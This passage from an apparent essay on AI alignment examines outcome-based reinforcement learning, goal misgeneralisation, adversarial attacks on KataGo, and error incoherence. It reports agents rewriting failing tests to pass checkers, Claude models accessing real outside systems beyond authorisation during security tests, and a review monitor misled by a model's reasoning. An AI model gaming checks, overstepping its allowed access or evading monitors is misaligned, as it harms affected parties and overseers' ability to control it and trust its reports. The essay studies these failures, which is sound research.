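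Marks and colleagues don't know how far such mechanisms have developed. During 2025, developers greatly increased the amount of training they do after pretraining, but the researchers' impression is that people could still predict the assistant's behaviour as well as before by thinking of it as a character. They think this could change if developers train models on tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

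## How much of an agent's behaviour comes from outcome-based reinforcement learning

Byrnes guessed in 2025 that imitation explains 99% of language models' skilled behaviour, but developers have since greatly scaled up outcome-based reinforcement learning. The more of an agent's behaviour comes from this training, the less we can rely on the good conduct that its network copied from human text.

### One update from four attempts

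Group Relative Policy Optimization has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward. Developers use anything from a few attempts per task to hundreds, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a coding agent might make four attempts to fix a bug that makes a test fail, with each attempt earning a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail. The attempts differ because the agent picks its words with some randomness.

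| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Reward minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Edited the wrong file | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Renamed an unrelated variable, then fixed the bug | 1 | +0.75 |
| 3 | Ran out of steps | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Fixed the bug but broke another test | 0 | −0.25 |

If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, the calculation is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

Δθ ∝ Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(attempt i)

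Some versions also divide each Aᵢ by the standard deviation of the rewards. That is 0.43 here, so Aᵢ becomes +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same Aᵢ applies to every token the agent wrote. The pointless renaming in attempt 2 gets as much credit as the repair, and the correct repair in attempt 4 becomes less likely. Over thousands of tasks, these errors in credit tend to cancel out, because pointless renaming also appears in failed attempts. But a trick that reliably passes the tests is consistently reinforced. If attempt 2 had deleted the failing test and the checker had accepted this, the deletion would have received the same +0.75.

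Each update is small. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common safeguard that limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of any one token. With the limit at 20%, if a token in a successful attempt starts at a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% brings no further gain. Some developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

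### A growing share of training compute

Developers rarely publish how much computation each stage of training used, so the evidence combines their own statements with outside estimates. The table's estimates come from *How far can reasoning models scale?*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The statements about Grok 4 and Composer 2.5 come from xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) and Cursor's *Composer*.

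| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% of pretraining | Estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | Under 1% of pretraining | Estimate, from the 140,000 chip-hours NVIDIA disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% of pretraining | Estimate |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Ten times as much as o1 | OpenAI disclosed the ratio, and Epoch AI infers that it refers to this stage |
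| Grok 4 (xAI) | "At pretraining scale" | Disclosed, without absolute figures |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | Less than 85% of all training | Disclosed, but the 85% includes other training |

xAI's phrase might mean as much compute as pretraining, or only a run on the same huge cluster. The company adds that it used over ten times more compute than before, which Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports as a comparison with the reinforcement learning for Grok 3. Epoch AI puts the whole of Grok 4's training at 246 million chip-hours and 490 million dollars, but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. None of these figures gives the share that went to reinforcement learning.

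Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's 85% figure covers "additional training and RL", and the additional training includes more pretraining on code. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, reports that Cursor used more compute to post-train an earlier version, Composer 1.5, than was used to pretrain the underlying model. Cursor may not be typical, since it starts from another company's pretrained network and specialises in coding.

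Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, from December 2026, cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic has apparently not disclosed how much of that compute went to reinforcement learning, and this share can grow while the total stays flat.

Even so, reinforcement learning clearly accounts for a growing share of training. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards (post-training), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). By one estimate in that analysis, developers could then increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would bring it level with pretraining after eight months. From there it could grow only about as fast as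 the total budget, which was rising roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI projected that reasoning training would reach the largest training budgets by 2026 if the pace held. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that major gains in ability were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning.

These gains take more and more compute. Microsoft AI (2026) reports long, log-linear improvement from reinforcement learning on its MAI-Thinking-1 model: each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of performance. Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of the time writing attempts one token after another. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning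 needs twice as many chip-hours for the same number of operations, so a run that divided its operations equally between the two stages would spend two thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

Pretraining remains important even as reinforcement learning's share of compute grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) works out the best division of a fixed compute budget in a simplified mathematical model. Pretraining gets the largest share, but better pretraining raises the share that reinforcement learning should get, because the later stage starts from a better model.

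### Four measures of influence

Compute is the easiest measure to find, but it doesn't measure how much the training changes a model's behaviour. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that DeepSeek spent about one million dollars on reinforcement learning for R1, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. R1's reasoning still improved greatly. In an illustrative example from Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5, two million dollars of post-training with the new methods lets a model with 20 million dollars of pretraining match one with 200 million. Post-training would be 9% of the smaller model's training cost but would replace 180 million dollars of pretraining.

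A compute total also doesn't show how the compute was used. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides this compute into generating attempts, updating the weights and judging results. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same compute budget allows fewer attempts or fewer updates. Wilhelm wants developers to publish this breakdown along with the total.

Another way to estimate reinforcement learning's influence is by how much it changes the weights. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that it changes them much less than pretraining does. Preference training is short and keeps the model close to its starting point. Outcome-based training uses more compute, but Byrnes thinks most of that compute goes to generating attempts, with relatively few updates to the weights. Phi-4-reasoning fits this description. By Epoch AI's reconstruction, its reinforcement learning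 had 90 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems, for a total of about 46,000 attempts and 460 million tokens.

Whether generation takes most of the compute depends on whether one counts operations or time. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the standard approximation that a network with P parameters needs 2P operations to generate a token and 6P to train on one. If the algorithm trains once on every token the agent writes, training takes three quarters of the operations. Generation can still take most of the time because it uses the chips inefficiently. Either way, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code brought out a malicious character.

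The information in each attempt suggests an even smaller role for reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. If the agent passes with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of a pass-or-fail test carries 1 bit of information on average if the agent has a 50% chance of passing, but only 0.08 bits if the chance is 1%, because almost every result is the expected failure. If each token of ordinary text carries two bits that the network couldn't predict, pretraining on 10,000 tokens supplies 20,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length supplies at most one. Much of the information in text is trivial, though, such as which of two synonyms an author preferred, while the test result concerns exactly what the developer wants the agent to do.

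### Counting improbability removed

Byrnes prefers to ask how unlikely a good answer was before each stage and how likely it was afterwards. He offers a partly invented example in which a user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. Each stage supplies log₂(probability after / probability before) bits:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | None |
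| Pretraining | 0.1% | log₂(10⁴⁷) ≈ 156.1 |
| Preference training | 1% | log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 30% | log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 95% of the total of about 164 bits and outcome-based training supplies 3%, so even Byrnes's own example falls a little short of his 99% figure. He concludes that later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others and rarely builds new ones.

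The result depends heavily on the first row. A proof twice as long might start at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Pretraining would then supply 322 bits to reach the same 0.1%, while outcome-based training would still supply 4.9, so its share of the total would halve. Most of pretraining's bits go towards what distinguishes a proof from gibberish, such as spelling, grammar and notation, which all sensible answers have in common. Outcome-based training's 4.9 bits make the proofs more likely to be correct, raising the number of correct proofs in 1,000 requests from 10 to 300.

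The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. Suppose an agent that can't fix a bug rewrites the failing test in 1% of attempts, and the checker rewards this. If training raises the rate to 64%, a 64-fold increase, it supplies log₂(64) = 6 bits. Pretraining may have supplied hundreds of bits towards writing valid code, but the agent needs those bits both to fix the bug and to rewrite the test, so they don't explain why it chose to rewrite the test. Imitation can therefore account for nearly all of an agent's competence while reinforcement learning determines how the agent uses it.

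Pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can select, because the algorithm can only reward behaviour that occurs. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts would have less than a 5% chance of appearing at all in Phi-4-reasoning's 46,000 attempts.

### New abilities or better aim

That limit is central to a dispute about what outcome-based training adds. On one view, this training only sharpens the model, making it choose good methods more often from those it already had. For example, suppose a model uses the right method for a problem 20% of the time and each of 16 wrong methods 5% of the time. Squaring every probability and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the right method's probability to 50%, without adding any knowledge or checking any answers.

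Yue and colleagues give the best-known evidence for this view. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. When a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Two invented problems show why this matters:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
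| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is ten times better with one attempt, but the original model is ahead with 256. The training that made the model reliable on A also eliminated its rare successes on B.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in their tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. On a hard mathematics competition, some trained models started nearly 30% ahead, but the base model overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

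A model given many attempts can reach the right number by wrong reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

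Yue and colleagues also found that six reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly and all left a large gap between the trained model's success rate with one attempt and the base model's with 256. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems it could solve. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites this work alongside 2025 papers by Karan and Du and by Venhoff and colleagues, which he says also play down the role of outcome-based training. Elsewhere, he is less sure how far to trust Yue and colleagues' numbers.

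A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that reinforcement learning's share of training has been growing, so earlier papers may no longer be a good guide. Yue and colleagues similarly restrict their conclusion to current methods, and they name longer training and agents that act over many steps as ways to get past the limit they found.

Longer training did make a difference in the key-and-hammer games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. Most of the longest runs learned to switch tools, while shorter runs made switching even rarer than it was before training. Switching was already present at a low rate, so a strict reader could call this sharpening too, but an experiment that stopped early would have found the opposite effect.

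The order of the tasks may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This could work because a network learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Practice on easier problems can make the necessary steps more common until some attempts at the hard problem succeed, and the algorithm can then reinforce those attempts.

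Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that when a model can already solve a task by using more computation per answer, doing so often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. But it also argues that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of computation at the time of use. It notes that there is little data on the returns to this training.

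Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would probably fail a test that allowed 1,024. If training raises each step to 99%, the agent succeeds 37% of the time. It could already do every step, but it now often finishes a task that it almost never finished before. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would eventually solve any problem, so they stress that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts. That standard is fair for problems with one short answer, and there it favours their view. Applied to long tasks, it would count many results of sharpening as new abilities. Language-model agents mostly do long tasks, so the finding that a base model "already had" the reasoning is less informative about them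 than about models that solve competition problems.

### Whether less of this training would be safer

If pretraining gives a model its human decency and outcome-based training selects for whatever works, then of two equally capable agents, the one with less outcome-based training might be safer. Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 2* supports this. In the example from the previous section, preference training left 40 reliably kind behaviours for every treacherous one because the raters couldn't tell them apart, but a test of success can favour one over the other.

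Suppose a model starts with 40 kind behaviours for every treacherous one, and each round of training keeps behaviours in proportion to how often they pass a checker. If kind behaviours pass 50% of the time and treacherous ones 60%, each round divides the ratio of kind to treacherous behaviours by 1.2. After 20 rounds, the ratio is about 1 to 1. If both passed a better checker equally often, the ratio would stay at 40 to 1.

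Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence in return for a worse ratio. He expects better checks to make the ratio worsen less for each gain in competence, since some early training environments had faults that let models succeed by lying and cheating. He doubts that checks can stop it worsening entirely, because an agent could do almost any task better if it secretly gathered more resources. His evidence is mostly reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. The reasoning models were also more capable and worked on harder tasks, so the reports don't show whether they would lie and cheat more than earlier models at equal capability.

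Agents with different amounts of reinforcement learning are hard to match on capability, because an agent with less of it has to get its abilities from somewhere else. Phi-4-reasoning had the smallest share of reinforcement learning in the table, but before that stage it learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Llama-Nemotron learned from DeepSeek-R1 in the same way. A student model can copy its teacher's ways of cheating along with its skills, so a low figure for the student may only mean that the selection happened during the teacher's training. This method, called distillation, has one safety advantage, because developers can read the teacher's examples and remove those that cheat before the student learns from them.

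Selection by outcome can also happen when a model is used, rather than during training. A developer could take a model with no outcome-based training, run it 256 times on each task and submit an attempt that passes the tests. If one attempt in 100 games the tests, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 256 will. On a task where honest attempts almost never pass, the submitted answer will probably be a cheat, as it might be from an agent trained on outcomes. But this selection does not change the model's weights. Once the developer fixes the tests, the cheating attempts no longer pass, whereas an agent that learned to cheat during training may keep trying to cheat.

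More pretraining is a third substitute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that matching the early reasoning methods would take about ten times as much pretraining. The extra text would also include bad examples as well as good ones.

The commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that reinforcement learning might produce agents that plan well and still have human-like goals, because it starts from a network that imitates people. Byrnes expects the effect of that imitation to weaken as developers select harder for competence, and argues that a language model could reach superintelligence only if human text influenced its behaviour far less than it does today. Neither says how much selection it would take to remove that effect, which also depends on whether such training leads agents to seek reward for its own sake.

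Researchers could test the main claim by training two copies of one pretrained network to the same success rate, one mostly by imitation of screened examples and the other mostly by outcome-based reinforcement learning. They would then count how often each copy cheats on tasks whose tests have a known gap. They would also need to vary the quality of the checks during training, because Byrnes's exchange rate implies that a long run with sound checks could do less damage than a short run with faulty ones.

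## Competent and incompetent failure in unfamiliar situations

Developers can count how often an agent cheats on the tasks they set, but an agent in use will also face situations they never thought of. A common claim is that in those situations a planner with the wrong goal finds new ways to achieve it, while a habit-like policy breaks down and does little damage.

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that amortised systems are safer than planners, partly because current networks almost certainly can't generalise arbitrarily far beyond their training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make the related claim that an agent that skilfully pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas one that loses its skills risks only "accidents due to incompetence".

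### Abilities and goals can fail separately

The common claim combines two questions: whether an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, and whether its goal does.

| | Goal carries over | Goal doesn't carry over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Abilities carry over** | An agent that practised with coins in varied places finds them in new levels | An agent that always found the coin at the right-hand end runs past a coin placed elsewhere |
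| **Abilities don't carry over** | A Go program still searches for a win but falls for a simple trick | An agent that suddenly sees its world upside down gets stuck in one spot |

Goal misgeneralisation is the top right cell. To tell it apart from mere breakdown, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent is seeking some reward R, and the other is that it is following some fixed policy d that needn't aim at anything:

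p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible policies

Here η is the weight given to each possibility in advance. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid world, one policy kept walking to where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The method gave a probability of 0.07 that this policy was goal-directed.

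The method infers a goal from competent behaviour, so it can't distinguish the two cells in the bottom row. The Go program belongs on the left only because its designers wrote the objective of winning into its search. If a learned policy has stopped doing anything coherent, there may be no fact about whether it still has its old goal.

### Skilful failure without planning

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent with a model-free algorithm and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin at random after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

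The agent still collects many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Almost all of the trained agent's success may come from running into coins along the way, though a rate near 60% could look like partial pursuit of the coin.

The training algorithm also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. It did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The same training had therefore taught one network two different wrong goals, one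 reflected in the agent's moves and the other in the critic's estimates. A planner that picked its moves by those estimates would have stopped at the wall.

Goals also misgeneralised in their other games:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
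- An agent that earned rewards for opening chests had trained with twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, much as the language model tested by Arghal and colleagues was drawn to a useless key.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably, but developers have to know which feature to vary in training.

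*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows that the same agent can fail competently or incompetently, depending on what changes. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it could follow an expert that did know. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with one that always took a wrong order, the agent navigated well but followed the expert from one penalty to the next, scoring far below a random policy. It could see its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the expert.

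These results refute the claim that a policy without built-in planning can only break down, but they don't show that such a policy is as dangerous as a planner. The test levels in CoinRun came from the same generator as the training levels, with only the coin moved, so the agent's skills didn't have to carry over very far. The agent also didn't invent a new way of getting to the right. Shah and colleagues imagine a catastrophe caused by a coding system whose learned goal is for people to click "merge" on its code. The system first gets clicks by writing useful code, and later by stealing money to bribe people. To do the latter, it has to work out a plan it never practised, so planning still matters for the worst outcomes.

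### Misgeneralised goals in language models

Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralisation in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model trained without reinforcement learning. They showed it ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking for the two unknown values. Gopher handled one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question, a rule that fitted all ten examples.

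Their other case is less certain. InstructGPT, an early assistant fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, then done the same with a harmful one. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. In that case the reward was at fault and the goal generalised as trained. Shah and colleagues add that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

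### Planners that fall for a trick

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plans by any ordinary standard, since it searches a tree of possible moves guided by a neural network, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but couldn't see the weights. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

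The opponent wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The opponent is otherwise so weak that human amateurs beat it. KataGo usually predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, often until one move before it loses the ring.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games KataGo lost |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
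| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Search helps, but searching ten million positions for a single move takes over an hour on expensive home hardware. Search probably doesn't solve the problem because, as in AlphaZero, it stops before the end of the game and relies on the network's estimates. If the network rates the ring as safe, every line of play that stops before the capture gets scored as a win.

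People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. But he is an unusually strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about sixth dan, roughly equal to an international master in chess, and says its readers probably couldn't do the same.

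*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, already adopted by KataGo's developer, was to train on positions containing rings. The resulting program defended well against the original attacker, but a new attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender, searching 512 positions per move, still lost 81% of games to a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computation. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and that program also lost to ring attacks. People see the new attacks as slight variations on the old one and find them no harder to defend against.

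The fault lies in KataGo's network, which is the amortised part, and a complete search would never fall for the trick. A supporter of the common claim could cite this in its defence, but nobody can search Go completely. Planners that work on hard problems are hybrids that depend on learned judgement, so they have its blind spots. A similar dependence explains why MuZero adjusts slowly after a change in reward. A language-model agent that simulates outcomes before acting depends even more on learned judgement, because it has no exact rules for what a command will do.

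Knowing whether a system is model-based or model-free isn't enough to predict how it will fail, because a system trained without planning can pursue a wrong goal skilfully, and a planner with the right goal can still fail through incompetence.

### Consistent errors and random errors

For language models, researchers can at least measure whether failures are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run the same model many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

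error = bias² + variance

incoherence = total variance / total error

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues treat failures that are mostly bias as a sign that the model consistently pursues the wrong objective, and failures that are mostly variance as closer to industrial accidents.

Suppose a coding agent attempts the same repair ten times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. The error is the average squared distance of the scores from 1.

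| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, though not every model took every test. Failures were more incoherent on questions that made the models reason longer. Such questions are also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. Software repairs that took more actions showed the same pattern.

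Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. With larger networks, bias fell much faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably, which would put their failures in the bottom left cell of the four-cell table.

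Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance to 0.02, and incoherence falls from 80% to 33%. A larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An agent that acts in the world often can't use averaging, because it can't undo its first attempt before making a second.

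Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their measure only partly supports this, because it records how consistent the results are, not why the agent failed. In the table's last row, the incoherence is 80% whether the agent made two careless mistakes or deliberately sabotaged the code twice. An agent that fails the same test for ten unrelated reasons has an incoherence of zero. Bias is also ambiguous, since a model may repeat a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. Arghal and colleagues raise the same difficulty for tests of whether an agent has a goal at all.

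Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks also limits their results. They believe that success on these tasks matched what the designers wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect more capable models to make fewer random errors and the consistent error from the bad reward to dominate. As they conclude, their results are therefore a reason to worry more about faulty rewards.

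### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. They worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, took harmful actions against real systems and discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

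In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It now considers that account too generous. Its investigators replayed parts of the records with small changes and found that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

These replays help distinguish two explanations. If the model was planning from a false belief, correcting the belief should change its action. If it was continuing out of habit, its recent actions should influence what it does next more than the correction does.

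Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, looks more like the second case. At one decision point, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, rising to 88% when there were stronger signs that it was. The model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When a line stated outright that the system was real, the model dropped its original plan in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

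A reckless planner might also behave like this, if it cared so much about the task that only certain harm would deter it. But another result is harder to explain this way. When the investigators reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The reminder was just as valid after three turns, so a planner should have given it the same weight. The model's own recent actions seem to have led it to continue, much as the agents in earlier experiments repeated old actions after their task had changed.

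Claude Opus 4.7 fits the first explanation better. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's site and the name matched. Further proof that the company was real made no difference. It engaged with the site in about 69% of replays, but a notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Its belief about permission therefore influenced what it did. Yet it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when the investigators asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

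In a third incident, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica. It took 31% of the evidence as a sign that the system was real, while a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time took 66% that way. The model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but this may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It always stopped when the investigators inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never stopped when they inserted one that the environment was simulated.

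Both mechanisms seem to have been at work. The models planned skilfully from a picture of their situation, and a tendency to keep going stopped them from correcting it. It is unclear where this tendency came from. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as it went on, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that reward steadily strengthened them. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. It also found that more training on tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle reduced average biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released scored 4.1.

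The incidents don't fit neatly into any of the four cells. The models' technical skills carried over to the real internet, but they misjudged where they were and what they were allowed to do. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. "Ability" in the table covers many abilities, and an agent can lose one and keep the rest.

### When incompetence does great harm

Incompetence can cause severe accidents when an agent's judgement fails but its other abilities remain powerful. In Shah and colleagues' sphere game, an agent that became disoriented stood still, and one that acted at random usually scored 0 or 1. These failures were harmless only because the game contains nothing an aimless agent could break. An agent with access to a company's records can do lasting damage with a single mistaken command.

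The harm also depends on whether different runs make the same mistake. Suppose an agent proposes a destructive step in 1% of tasks, and the step goes ahead only if at least two of three separate runs propose it. If the runs err independently, the rate falls to about 0.03%. If they tend to err on the same tasks, it stays near 1%. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of the same test, all of which mistook the same real company for the target. Four runs is a small sample, but in this case a long, difficult task produced a consistent error even though the agent wasn't pursuing a wrong goal.

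A rare mistake can become frequent if someone finds out how to trigger it. The Go program KataGo almost never loses to people in normal play, but it lost almost every game against an opponent trained to find its weakness. Language-model agents read web pages and messages written by strangers, so an attacker has many chances to put them in a situation where their judgement fails.

A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the monitors developers use to catch it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reviews records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the monitored model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

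## Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

An agent trained on game levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end can learn to seek the right-hand end instead of the coin. Tasks in outcome-based training have little in common except that success brings reward, so an agent might learn to pursue reward itself. Such an agent would behave well wherever it expected good behaviour to be rewarded, but it would also have a motive to deceive whoever awards the reward or to take control of the reward process.

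### Turner's argument, premise by premise

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward is unlikely to become the agent's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. A coding agent that preferred an unfixed bug with a recorded score of 1 to a fixed bug with a recorded score of 0 would meet this definition, even if it didn't represent reward or search for it.

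His case has four main premises:

1. *Reward changes the network without telling it what to want.* In the update rule for reinforcement learning, the reward only scales a change to the weights. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it.
2. *Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent already acts on them.* If the robot works in a blue room, it has no more reason to start out thinking "this will bring reward" than "this will make the wall blue".
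3. *Selection for reward is also selection for whatever accompanies reward.* If the robot gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things.
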